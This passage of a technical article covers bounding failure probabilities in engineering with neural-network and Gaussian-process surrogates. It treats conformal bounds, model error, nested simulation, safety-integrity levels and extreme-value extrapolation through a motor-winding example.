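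A second test shows what a more flexible band costs. Sadeghi modelled an oscillator that fails when it moves too far, and gave some of the input means only as ranges, so even the reference answer is a range, 0.013 to 0.071. Both bands had 1,000 training points:

| Band | Upper bound from counting | Largest violation probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.123 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Cubic | 0.074 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

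The cubic band no longer looks much better than the quadratic one once the violation probability is added, because it has up to 90 support points, compared with 33, and so its guarantee is weaker. These sums also hold only on average over the ranges of the input means, not for the worst combination. For a beam with a failure probability between 0.40 and 0.81, however, the expansion was only 0.02 and hardly mattered.

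Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026) omit the expansion in *AK-MCS-C2*. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process with conformal intervals, and they run each new simulation at the input with the widest interval among those that contain the limit. They compute the share of inputs whose intervals lie wholly in the failure region and the share whose intervals lie at least partly in it, and call these certified lower and upper bounds. They stop adding simulations when the two shares differ by no more than 0.001.

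The intervals of Jaber and colleagues have a target coverage of 90%, so by the inequality we must add 0.10 to the upper share to bound the failure probability. The true failure probabilities in their four tests were between 0.002 and 0.073, all below 0.10. One of their two types of interval is formally guaranteed only 80% coverage, and its coverage at the end of the search was between 74% and 80% in three of the tests. They acknowledge that choosing the simulations adaptively also violates exchangeability.

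The estimates were still accurate, with median errors below 6% for both types of interval. When an interval misses the true response, the failure count changes only if the two lie on opposite sides of the limit, and the search focuses mostly on inputs where that could happen. The coverage guarantee therefore does not ensure accurate estimates, and the evidence for their accuracy comes from four test problems.

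### Interval neural networks

In *Efficient Training of Interval Neural Networks for Imprecise Training Data*, Sadeghi, De Angelis and Patelli (2019) replace the polynomial at the centre of the band with a neural network. They train it to minimise the largest error in each random batch of data instead of the average error. With batches of 200 points, this amounts to minimising the error that about 1 in 200 training points exceeds. A second output can make the band's width vary with the input.

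Fitting a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the number of adjustable weights no longer limits the number of support points. Scenario theory has a version for this case, but it involves counting the support points, which requires training the network many times. Sadeghi and colleagues instead count how many test points fall outside the band and use that count to compute a confidence interval for the violation probability.

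They tried this on the 1,030 concrete tests that Qu and colleagues later used for their map of recipes. The band extended 14.6 MPa either side of the prediction, two and a half times the typical error of an ordinary network. Of 206 test points, 8 (3.9%) fell outside the band. This is well above the 0.5% that the training aims for, so the network fitted its training data better than new data. With 99.9% confidence, the violation probability is between 0.0097 and 0.10.

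For concrete that must reach 40 MPa, the inequality flags every mixture with a prediction below 54.6 MPa and adds 0.10 to the bound for the rest. This bound is weak for a structural material, but it holds regardless of how well the network was trained or how the noise is distributed.

Counting misses also gives a tighter bound than Chebyshev's inequality. On a benchmark with 9,000 test points, 671 fell outside a band with an average half-width of 0.29, which puts the violation probability at no more than 8.3%. An ordinary network with the same design had a mean squared error of about 0.021, so for a band of the same width, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 0.021 / 0.29², or about 25%.

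The name "interval neural network" can also mean a network whose weights are intervals, as in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026). These networks take a range for each input, such as a load known only to lie between two values, and estimate the lowest and highest response within those ranges. Faza and colleagues distinguish this from predicting the scatter of an output whose inputs are known. An interval estimated from input ranges has no miss rate, so the failure inequality doesn't apply to it until someone measures how often real outcomes fall outside it.

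### When the response can only rise

For a deterministic simulation, physical knowledge can replace the miss rate. If more load, warmer air and weaker cooling can only make the winding hotter, then whenever a simulated state stays below the limit, every milder state is also safe. The failure probability is at most the total probability of the states not yet proved safe, with no α added.

*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) lists results for methods of this kind. With three inputs and a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the upper bound after 200 simulations was 2 in 10,000. With five inputs, the bound after 250 simulations was 6 in 10,000. With six inputs and a true value of 1 in 1,000, the bound after 300 simulations was 12 in 1,000. The bound did not fall below the true value in any of these cases.

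The assumption needs checking for each machine. A winding with a second cooling duct that opens only under heavy load could run cooler at that load than at a moderate one, so a safe result at heavy load would not prove that the milder states are safe.

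## What model error does to the failure probability

Upper bounds on the failure probability can hold even for a poor network, but they are often many times larger than the true value. The plug-in failure probability is sharper because it treats the network's mean and noise as exact. An engineer who wants an estimate between the two can estimate how wrong the network might be and carry that error through the calculation.

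### A standard error of 3 °C

Suppose a network predicts a mean of 140 °C and noise of 5 °C for the winding's middle duty state, and the predicted mean has a standard error of 3 °C, perhaps estimated from the disagreement within an ensemble. The true mean, M, then follows a normal distribution around 140 °C, and each possible M gives a conditional failure probability of 1 − Φ((155 − M) / 5).

| | Calculation | Conditional failure probability |
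|---|---|---|
| Plug-in value | 1 − Φ(15 / 5) | 0.00135 |
| Average over model error | 1 − Φ(15 / √(5² + 3²)) | 0.005 |
| 95th percentile | 1 − Φ((155 − 144.9) / 5) | 0.022 |

The hourly peak equals 140 °C plus the model error plus the noise, so the average chance of passing the limit uses the sum of the two variances. This average is almost four times the plug-in value, although the network's prediction is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance of passing the limit rises by 0.0068 if the true mean is 143 °C but falls by only 0.0012 if it is 137 °C.

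The plug-in value is the median of the possible failure probabilities, so the true probability is as likely to be above it as below. The plug-in value is good enough for a first comparison of designs that the network predicts equally well.

The average is the right figure for expected costs. If the motor spends 1,000 hours a year in this state and each hour above the limit costs $1,000 in insulation life, the expected cost is about $5,000 a year. The plug-in value gives $1,350. An engineer who relied on the plug-in value would reject a $3,000-a-year cooling upgrade that is worth buying if it prevents nearly all of the overheating.

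The 95th percentile matters when a requirement concerns the failure rate itself. For example, a customer may demand 95% confidence that the winding exceeds its limit in fewer than 1 hour in 100. The average failure probability is below that rate but the 95th percentile is not, so the engineer has to improve the cooling or estimate the mean temperature more precisely. Twenty-five independent hours on a test bench would give the mean with a standard error of 1 °C. If the test confirmed a mean of 140 °C, the 95th percentile would fall to about 0.004.

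The noise alone is enough only if the model error is small beside both the noise and the margin to the limit. For a distant limit even that is too lax. With normal noise, an error of b degrees in the mean multiplies the conditional failure probability by roughly

exp(b × margin / noise variance)

An error of 1 °C therefore almost doubles the failure probability in the middle state and quadruples it in the coolest state, where the margin is 35 °C. In the hottest state, where the limit is less than one standard deviation away and the approximation is poor, the exact increase is 16%. For the model error to have little effect on the probability, it must be small compared with the noise variance divided by the margin, which is 25/15, or 1.7 °C, in the middle state. With a standard error of 0.5 °C, the average probability is only 5% above the plug-in value, but the 95th percentile is 70% above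 it.

The effect is smaller over all duty states, because most of the winding's failures come from the hottest state. With a standard error of 3 °C in every state, the average failure probability is 0.0033, compared with a plug-in value of 0.0028. If the network's predictions are too low by the same amount in every state, the 95th percentile of the failure probability is 0.007.

These figures assume that the 5 °C is pure noise. A learned noise variance tends to include the squared error of the mean, so a network that is 3 °C off may already output a noise standard deviation of 5.8 °C. Its plug-in value would then be 0.005 without correction, and adding the 3 °C again would raise the result to 0.011. An engineer who can't tell which case applies could report both values.

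### Errors that hours and machines share

The noise changes from hour to hour, but the network's error in estimating the mean stays the same. Merging the two into a single standard deviation of 5.8 °C and treating each hour as an independent draw therefore gives the right failure probability for one hour but not for many.

Over 1,000 hours in the middle state, the winding would have a 0.6% chance of never exceeding the limit if each hour had an independent 0.005 chance of exceeding it. But if the true mean is 137 °C, the winding will probably never exceed the limit, and if it is 143 °C, the winding will exceed the limit about eight times. Averaged over all possible errors, the chance of no exceedance is 37%. The expected number of exceedances is about five in both calculations. Merging the two parts of the uncertainty therefore gives the right expected number, but it spreads the exceedances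 evenly over all cases, when some cases have few or none and others have many.

For a single machine, merging therefore overstates the chance of at least one failure. For backups it errs in the dangerous direction, as it did for the two standby pumps with the same cooling model. Suppose that a plant has several motors, any one of which can carry the load in an emergency, and that the same network predicted the temperature of all of them. The table gives the chance, per million emergency hours in the middle state, that every motor overheats:

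| Number of motors | Merged and treated as independent | With a shared model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 2 | 25 | 156 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 12 |

One motor overheating is evidence that the prediction was too low for all of them, so the chance that a second one overheats rises from 0.5% to 3%. Adding a third motor cuts the risk by a factor of 13, rather than the 200 expected if the motors failed independently. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen showed this kind of dependence both for systems of several components and for a single component over time.

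Nuclear risk analysts call it state-of-knowledge correlation, and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, has published guidance on it. Wilson and Hunt (2000), however, argued that the theory gives overly conservative answers for components whose failure rates come from the same distribution, and that assuming no correlation is more realistic and still conservative.

Whether they are right depends on what the distribution describes. If the 3 °C comes from real differences between motors of the same type, each motor has its own mean, and the independent column is correct. If it comes from the network's error about the type, every motor has the same mean, and the shared column is correct. The network gives the same prediction for motors with the same inputs, so they share most of its error. A backup of a different design, rated by a physical test, would share much less of it.

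### Averages, bands and boxes

Averaging over noise and model error gives a single failure probability. In *Reliability analysis under epistemic uncertainty*, Nannapaneni and Mahadevan (2016) use an auxiliary variable to represent both on a single level, so that one simulation loop covers them.

Nested simulation keeps them apart by using two loops:

1. Draw one possible error of the network, or pick one member of an ensemble.
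2. Hold it fixed and average the conditional failure probability over the duty states.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times and sort the results.

The output is a range of failure probabilities. For the middle state alone, 90% of them lie between 0.00003 and 0.022. With an ensemble, the outer loop has only one draw per network. The five invented networks in the discussion of ensembles predicted means from 138 to 143 °C. Their conditional failure probabilities lie between 0.0003 and 0.007 and average 0.0023. The network that predicted 143 °C contributes more than 60% of that average.

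A probability box, or p-box, sets lower and upper limits on the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a quantity is at or below each value. It does not require a distribution for the model error. If the engineer assumes only that the network's mean is within 6 °C of the truth, the conditional failure probability lies between 0.000013 and 0.036, and the p-box gives no information about which values in that range are more likely.

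Li and colleagues compared the main approaches on their textbook structure, which has a failure probability of 0.0027 when the means and standard deviations of resistance and load are known exactly. Their epistemic uncertainty is about these input distributions rather than a network's error, but the calculations have the same form. They let each mean vary by ±10%, the standard deviation of the resistance vary between 9 and 11, and that of the load between 3 and 5.

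With normal distributions, this gave failure probabilities from 0.00005 to 0.028. Allowing any shape of distribution within the box raised the upper value only to 0.030. Li and colleagues searched for the extremes by random sampling, so their results fall slightly short of them; the exact upper value for normal distributions is 0.0285. They consider a range this wide too coarse for most analyses, though an engineer checking an existing structure may need only the upper value.

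They also tried fuzzy probability, which repeats the p-box calculation for a nested series of wider input ranges. This shows how quickly the upper failure probability would fall if measurements narrowed the ranges, though it adds no information about the inputs. In their example this probability fell steadily, so they recommended collecting data and moving to a Bayesian model.

The Bayesian model gives each uncertain mean and standard deviation a prior distribution, here with a spread of 20%. The average failure probability was 0.022, eight times the plug-in value, and the 95% interval ran from almost zero to 0.16. Li and colleagues then updated the priors with five invented measurements of resistance and five of load, and report that the intervals narrowed. The standard deviation of the failure probability did fall relative to its mean, from 2.2 times to 0.8 times, but the new 95% interval,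 0.004 to 0.24, is wider than the old one. The measured loads averaged 31, compared with a prior mean of 20, so the data mainly showed that the structure was more dangerous than the analyst had believed. Data that reduce uncertainty about the inputs therefore need not narrow the interval for the failure probability.

### Should ignorance have a probability distribution?

Engineers disagree about whether to use the outer loop. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an emerging consensus in engineering that probability theory suits random variation, while ignorance may need a different method so that the two aren't confused.

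This view is easiest to justify when several unknown errors add up. Suppose the network's predicted mean may be off for four reasons, each contributing an error of at most 3 °C. The engineer knows only that the total error is at most 12 °C. If the engineer treats the four errors as independent and uniformly distributed, the total has a standard deviation of 3.5 °C, and a total near 12 °C becomes almost impossible. But this result depends on assuming that the errors tend to cancel, and the engineer has no evidence that they do.

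*Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* (Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues, 2025) proposes possibility theory as an alternative for representing epistemic uncertainty in machine learning. Each value gets a rating between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible). The rating of a set of values is the highest rating in the set, not the sum, so spreading belief over many values doesn't make each one look unlikely.

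Bayesians reply that people still have to decide. A plant can't determine from an interval of 0.000013 to 0.036 whether the $3,000 cooling upgrade is worthwhile, and if it always uses the upper end, it spends money on protection against errors that nobody thinks likely. Once the engineer says how likely those errors are, the interval becomes a distribution. Hickey and Langley (2022), in *Alternative metrics for design decisions*, recall the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's argument for keeping both concepts of probability, one for frequencies and one for degrees of belief.

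Li and colleagues consider intervals, fuzzy sets and Bayesian models compatible, and suggest moving from one to the next as information improves. For critical decisions, they advise using several and checking whether they lead to the same choice. Chabridon (2020) is more cautious, because it is hard to name a best method while epistemic uncertainty itself remains hard to define.

The choice between a distribution and an interval for a network's error can depend on the available data. If engineers have measured a duty state repeatedly, they can compare many predicted means with observed ones and use those errors to estimate a distribution. At a load that the records don't cover, any distribution is a guess, and an interval based on physical limits better reflects what is known.

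### What a nested band describes

Researchers at the University of Waterloo object to how engineers interpret the bands from nested simulation. Their paper, *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, uses the example of a pipe that leaks once a crack has formed and grown through the wall. The time to a leak is the time until the crack starts plus the wall thickness divided by the growth rate. Both the starting time and the growth rate are random.

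The example uses two simulation runs, each with 100 outer and 100 inner trials. The starting time is in the outer loop in the first run, and the growth rate is in the outer loop in the second. The average probability of a leak is the same in both runs, but the bands around it are clearly different. Jyrkama and Pandey (2015) conclude in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* that such bands describe parameter uncertainty or sensitivity, and are unrelated to confidence in the failure probability.

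The same effect occurs in the winding. Its 5 °C of noise could consist of 4 °C from airflow and 3 °C from everything else, both known exactly. The 95th percentile of the conditional failure probability is 0.0025 with airflow in the outer loop and 0.006 with the other effects there. The average is 0.00135 in both cases. Neither band reflects ignorance, because both causes vary from hour to hour.

The objection holds for variables like these, and some software makes the mistake easy. The xLPR code for pipe fracture, for example, lets users label many inputs as either aleatory or epistemic. But the University of Waterloo makes an exception for unknown parameters of a distribution, where the failure probability itself is uncertain and the band is meaningful. The network's error about the mean is such a parameter, so it belongs in the outer loop, while airflow belongs in the inner one.

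### Gauss–Hermite quadrature

Nested simulation can be slow if each pass through the inner loop is expensive. In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, Tootchi and Du (2025) replace the outer loop with a few well-chosen values. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, not a neural network. For inputs x it gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation τ(x) for its own error. They write the response as

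Y = μ(X) + U τ(X)

where X are the random inputs and U is a standard normal variable. The method has four steps:

1. Choose between 5 and 20 values of U, together with their weights, from Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a standard rule for averaging a smooth function over a normal distribution.
2. For each value u, treat μ(x) + u τ(x) as if it were the exact response.
3. Compute the failure probability over the random inputs with the first-order reliability method (FORM). This method converts the inputs to standard normal variables, finds the failure point nearest the origin and replaces the edge of the failure region there with a flat plane. If the distance to that point is β, the failure probability is Φ(−β).
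4. Add up the failure probabilities, each multiplied by its weight.

Even three values give an accurate average for the winding's middle state. The rule places them at −1.73, 0 and 1.73, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The corresponding true means are 134.8, 140 and 145.2 °C, and the conditional failure probabilities are 0.00003, 0.00135 and 0.025. Their weighted sum is 0.0051, which agrees with the exact average.

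Tootchi and Du compared this with an ordinary FORM calculation with U as an extra input. That calculation works poorly near training points, where τ(x) is tiny and the edge of the failure region forms sharp peaks. Their examples were a one-variable formula, a gearbox shaft under random force and torque, and a bracket that bends too far under load. The table gives failure probabilities per 1,000, with the error relative to Monte Carlo simulation on the same surrogate in brackets.

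| Example | Training points | True model | Monte Carlo on the surrogate | Ordinary FORM | FORM with quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 3 | 4.01 | 0.85 | 1.09 (28%) | 0.84 (1.3%) |
| Shaft | 200 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.32 (8%) | 1.30 (6%) |
| Bracket | 10 | not computed | 1.54 | 1.81 (17%) | 1.56 (1.5%) |

Tootchi and Du partly present the errors of 28%, 8% and 17% as the result of ignoring the surrogate's uncertainty. But the ordinary FORM calculation appears to include that uncertainty already, through U, and in the bracket example it clearly does. The percentages therefore measure the difference between two ways of averaging over the same model error. To show the effect of ignoring that error, Tootchi and Du would need to report a failure probability computed from the surrogate's mean alone, which they don't do for any of the examples.

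In the first example, the quadrature almost perfectly reproduces the surrogate's failure probability, which is about a fifth of the true model's. Including the model error didn't help, because the Gaussian process had underestimated it.

The method also gives a standard deviation for the failure probability. In the formula example it was about as large as the average, so the true value was still nearly four standard deviations from the average. For the bracket it was 3.9 times the average. Given the surrogate's own error estimate, these standard deviations are upper limits, because fixing U makes the surrogate wrong in the same direction at every input, whereas a Gaussian process's errors at distant inputs can partly cancel. The average doesn't depend on how errors at different inputs are related.

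Another response is to reduce the model error near the limit, where it can change the failure count. In *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) first fit a surrogate to the whole range of inputs and mark a buffer zone where its prediction is close to the limit. They then run new simulations inside the zone, fit local surrogates to them and repeat until the estimate settles. The search by Jaber and colleagues also concentrates simulations where errors can affect the count. The method relies on the first surrogate to place the zone, so a surrogate as poor as the three-point one above could put it in the wrong region.

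### Nine training points

Experiments can measure how fast model error grows when data are scarce, and whether a network's uncertainty estimate grows as fast. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, using data on boiling in heated tubes. The critical heat flux is the rate of heating at which boiling water abruptly stops cooling a surface well. In a reactor, exceeding it can damage the fuel. The networks predict this limit, so the dangerous error is a prediction that is too high.

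One study trained models on 7,350 experiments and again on nine (0.1% of the filtered data), using the same test set both times. It compared an ensemble of 20 networks, a Bayesian neural network and a deep Gaussian process, which stacks Gaussian processes in layers. Each method had a pure version and hybrid versions that learned only the correction to an established formula, either Biasi or Bowring. On their own, the two formulas have average errors of about 7%.

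| Model | Average error, 7,350 points | Average error, 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pure ensemble | 1.9% | 35% |
| Pure Bayesian network | 2.8% | 90% |
| Pure deep Gaussian process | 6.3% | 63% |
| Ensemble correcting the Biasi formula | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Bayesian network correcting the Biasi formula | 2.8% | 9.6% |

With nine points, the pure Bayesian network predicted nearly the same value for every tube. Results in practice could be worse than those in the table, because Furlong and colleagues used a validation set of several hundred experiments to choose the networks' design, and an engineer with nine measurements wouldn't have one.

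The pure ensemble's poor predictions could be detected from the disagreement among its networks, which rose on average from 1.5% to 24% of the predicted value. Its uncertainty estimates were somewhat too large overall. The hybrid ensembles were far more accurate but overconfident. For the one based on the Biasi formula, the average disagreement was only 1.9%, while the root-mean-square error was 8.8%. All 20 networks start from the same formula and add small corrections, so they share most of its error.

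That makes the hybrid the more dangerous model in a plug-in calculation. Suppose an operator keeps the heat flux 10% below the predicted limit. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1.9%, the chance of exceeding the true limit would be about 1 in 10 million. But 17% of the hybrid's test predictions were wrong by more than 10%. If half of those predictions were too high, the chance would be about 1 in 12.

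Including model error in a failure calculation helps only to the extent that the error is estimated accurately. If the winding's standard error were 6 °C instead of 3 °C, the average conditional failure probability in the middle state would be 0.027 instead of 0.005, and its 95th percentile would be 0.15.

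## How small a failure probability the data can support

Most of the winding's failures occur in a state whose mean temperature is 5 °C below the limit, so an engineer could count them in a few months of logging. A component that must fail less than once in a million hours can't spend much time in such a state. In nearly all its duty states, the mean must be several standard deviations below the limit, so its failure probability depends on the tail of the noise distribution, where there is almost no data.

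### Errors in the size and shape of the noise

If the noise is normal and a network underestimates its standard deviation by 10%, a limit three standard deviations above the mean appears to be 3/0.9, or 3.33, standard deviations away. The table shows how this error changes the conditional failure probability at several distances. The last column is for noise with the same mean and variance that follows Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom.

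| True distance to the limit | Normal noise | Normal noise, standard deviation set 10% too low | Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 standard deviations | 0.266 | 0.244 | 0.228 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.00135 | 0.00043 | 0.0059 |
| 5 standard deviations | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00066 |
| 7 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00014 |

The 10% error understates the failure probability by a factor of about 3 when the limit is three standard deviations from the mean, and by a factor of about 21 when it is five. For a limit k standard deviations from the mean, each 1% error in the standard deviation changes the probability by roughly (k² + 1)%, which is 10% at k = 3 and 26% at k = 5.

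An error of 10% in the standard deviation is not unusual. The standard deviation of n independent normal outcomes has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2n), so 50 hours in one duty state give an estimate within about 10%. Estimating the probability at five standard deviations to within 10% requires knowing the standard deviation to within 0.4%, which takes about 34,000 hours in that state. A network can also use data from neighbouring states, but its learned variance has errors from poor fit or overfitting. Only 88.0% of new points fell within two predicted standard deviations of the mean predicted by Nix and Weigend's laser network. If the errors were normal, a predicted standard deviation 22% too low would explain this, and it would understate the failure probability at three true standard deviations by a factor of 24.

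An error in the distribution's shape matters even more. At five standard deviations, the t-distribution gives a failure probability more than 2,000 times that of the normal distribution. Yet an interval of ±1.96 standard deviations covers 94.7% of outcomes from the t-distribution, compared with 95% for the normal. These figures are close partly because engineers usually check near 1.9 standard deviations, where the two distributions have equal tail probabilities. The t-distribution has more outcomes than the normal near the centre and far out, but fewer in between. Distinguishing 94.7% coverage from 95% would take about 30,000 test hours.

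Comparing likelihoods is more sensitive, and with a few hundred residuals from one duty state it would usually favour the t-distribution. But a network's residuals come from many states, each with its own noise estimate, and errors in those estimates also make the pooled residuals look heavy-tailed. A good fit is also weak evidence about events too rare to appear reliably in the data. If a fault pushes the winding over its limit in one hour out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a 1,000-hour record contains no such hour. A normal distribution would then fit the record well, but for a limit five standard deviations away it would give a failure probability about 3,500 times too low.

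With t-distributed noise in all three states, the winding's overall failure probability would still be only 0.0029, because the hottest state contributes most of it. Better cooling in that state would lower the failure probability but make the calculation depend more on the tail of the noise distribution.

### What a record without failures shows

Counting failures avoids any assumption about shape. If the failure probability is p and the hours are independent, the chance of no failure in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p gives

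p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A thousand failure-free hours support an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the probability of failure per hour. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. A hundred motors could supply those hours in four months if they are a fair sample of the motors in question and run through the same mix of duty states. Consecutive hours on one motor provide less evidence because they aren't independent.

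Conformal calibration has a similar lower limit on the miss rate it can guarantee. A new score exceeds all n calibration scores with probability 1/(n + 1), so no finite prediction bound can guarantee a lower miss rate. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration hours, however good the network is.

The floor is about a third of 3/n because it is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For the set in hand, the chance that a new score exceeds the highest calibration score could be above that average, but it is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

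Nuclear engineers use this reasoning to decide how many times to run a simulation of a reactor accident. For realistic simulations of a loss of coolant, US rules cited by the regulator, the NRC, require engineers to quantify the uncertainty and show a "high probability" that the results stay within the limits. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes a criterion that requires the fuel's metal cladding to stay at or below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%.

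Analysts draw the uncertain inputs at random for each run and take the highest temperature from all the runs. The chance that all n temperatures fall below the true 95% quantile is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. The highest temperature from 59 runs is therefore an upper bound on the 95% quantile with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the 99% quantile, the same formula gives 299 runs at 95% confidence and 459 runs at 99% confidence.

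Wilks' bound is rather loose. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a normal distribution, whose 95% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 59 values averaged 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, 41% too high. The fourth-highest of 153 values, which gives the same guarantee, averaged 1.99, 21% too high. They recommended 153 runs for a safety code at Idaho National Laboratory.

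The 5% chance of exceeding a limit applies only once a rare accident has happened, and would be far too high for a machine in daily use. The figure also covers only the uncertainties that the analysts vary between runs, so an error in the simulation that all 59 runs share doesn't show up in the result.

### Failure rates that safety standards demand

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a relay that shuts down an overheating motor. It sorts the required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the bands as a failure probability per demand for functions that have to act less than once a year, and as dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously. The table adds the failure-free record that the 3/n rule requires to reach the upper end of each band.

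| Level | Failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, accepts no claim below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for a system in continuous use. Some industries exclude safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4) as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, while railway signalling relies on it.

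The bands apply to the relay, not the winding, but the winding determines how often the relay has to act. At 0.0028 per hour, a motor that runs all year exceeds its limit during about 24 hours a year, so the relay falls under the stricter per-hour requirements. Showing that the winding overheats less than once a year would take about 26,000 hours, or three years, without overheating.

Dividing the task this way lets engineers support lower rates than any single record could. The accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the relay's probability of failure per demand. If there is one demand a year and the relay fails once in 1,000 demands, there is one accident in 1,000 years, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. An engineer could support the demand rate with 26,000 hours of observation and the failure probability with 3,000 trials of the relay, whereas testing the combination directly would take about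 26 million hours.

This requires assuming that the parts fail independently. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through the example of a pressure-protection system in which either of two valves can stop the flow. The system has a failure probability of 1.29 in 1,000 demands. About 0.95 of that comes from both valves failing for a shared reason, which assumes that 10% of valve failures are shared. If the sensors share more failures and inspections miss some faults, the total rises to 3.39 in 1,000. Lundteigen notes that such calculations leave out some kinds of failure and depend on uncertain data, which is one reason each safety integrity level also brings requirements for design, software and working procedures.

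### Extrapolating with extreme-value models

If the outcome is a maximum, such as an hour's peak temperature, theory gives some guidance about its tail. The maximum of many similar, independent quantities tends towards a generalised extreme value distribution, much as their sum tends towards a normal one. The distribution has a centre c, a width w and a shape ξ. For a small probability p, the level that the maximum exceeds with probability p is approximately

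c + (w/ξ) (p^(−ξ) − 1)

or c + w ln(1/p) when ξ is zero. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, and a negative ξ means that the outcome has a finite upper limit. For the 50-year load of a wind turbine, p is 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. The design load then lies 7.7 widths above the centre if ξ is −0.1, 14.8 widths if it is zero, and 34 widths if it is 0.1. An engineer has to estimate ξ from ordinary data, which contain few or none of the extreme events that depend on it most.

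Lee and colleagues extrapolated to 50 years for three turbines, one of which had only 1,154 ten-minute records, or eight days of data. By the 3/n rule, a record of that length supports a probability of about 0.0026, which is 7,000 times the target. They compared the usual wind-speed bins with their own smooth model. The estimates of the load on a blade, with 95% intervals, were:

| Length of record | Separate bins | Smooth model |
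|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 6.71 (6.24 to 7.49) | 4.80 (4.61 to 5.02) |
| 4 days | 0.786 (0.682 to 0.957) | 0.589 (0.547 to 0.646) |
| 40 days | 0.527 (0.480 to 0.621) | 0.438 (0.405 to 0.476) |

The loads are in millions of newton-metres. The estimates differ by 40% for the turbine with eight days of data, and the intervals don't overlap for any of the three turbines. The intervals show how much each method's estimate would vary with the data, but not how wrong the method itself might be.

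The smooth model is probably closer to the truth. On held-out records, it predicted quantiles up to the 99th percentile better than the bins did. In a simulation where the true loads were known, the bins tended to overestimate extreme loads, and more so for rarer loads. But the held-out test stops at events that occur once in 100 intervals, while the design load is for an event that occurs once in 2.6 million. To extrapolate that far, the estimate assumes that ξ is the same at all wind speeds and that no new mechanism appears in stronger winds.

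### Physical limits and targeted simulation

A physical limit on the response can rule out the far tail. Suppose a current limiter keeps the heat in a winding at or below 1,000 watts, the cooling system holds the temperature rise to 0.1 °C per watt, and the cooling air is never above 40 °C. The winding then can't exceed 140 °C, whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

The limit holds only while the limiter and the cooling system work. If a blocked fan doubles the temperature rise, the same heat could bring the winding to 240 °C. The failure probability is then mainly the probability that the fan or limiter fails, which may not be small. But estimating that probability from the records of thousands of similar fans is easier than extrapolating a temperature curve. The turbines show why the condition of such a mechanism matters. Two of them turn their blades to shed load above a certain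 wind speed, and their loads tend to fall above that speed. On the older one, which has a less capable control system, the loads still vary widely in strong winds.

When a simulation is available, an engineer can sample failures more often than they would naturally occur. Estimating a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to within 10% by counting would take about 350 million draws. Importance sampling draws the noise from a distribution centred on the limit, so that about half the draws are failures, and weights each failure by the ratio of its true probability density to its sampling density. For normal noise and a limit five standard deviations from the mean, about 570 draws give the same accuracy.

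Those draws reduce only the sampling error. If the simulation's noise is 10% too low, the estimated failure probability is still too low by a factor of 21. On a test bench, an engineer can choose severe loads and hot air to get more failures per hour, but can't choose variation that nobody has measured. The engineer must also reweight the results by how often such conditions occur in service, which brings back the uncertainty about the mix of duty states.

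### Learned Gaussian overbounds

Satellite navigation for aircraft has a similar problem. An aircraft needs a protection level, which is a bound that its position error exceeds only with a very small probability. The error is a sum of contributions from the ionosphere, the lower atmosphere, reflected signals and other sources. Engineers replace the distribution of each contribution with a Gaussian overbound, a normal curve with a tail at least as heavy as the true one. For the upper tail, with M and S as the curve's mean and standard deviation, this requires

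P(Y > y) ≤ 1 − Φ((y − M) / S)

If the inequality holds at a winding's operating limit, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the conditional failure probability, and there is no separate miss rate to add to it.

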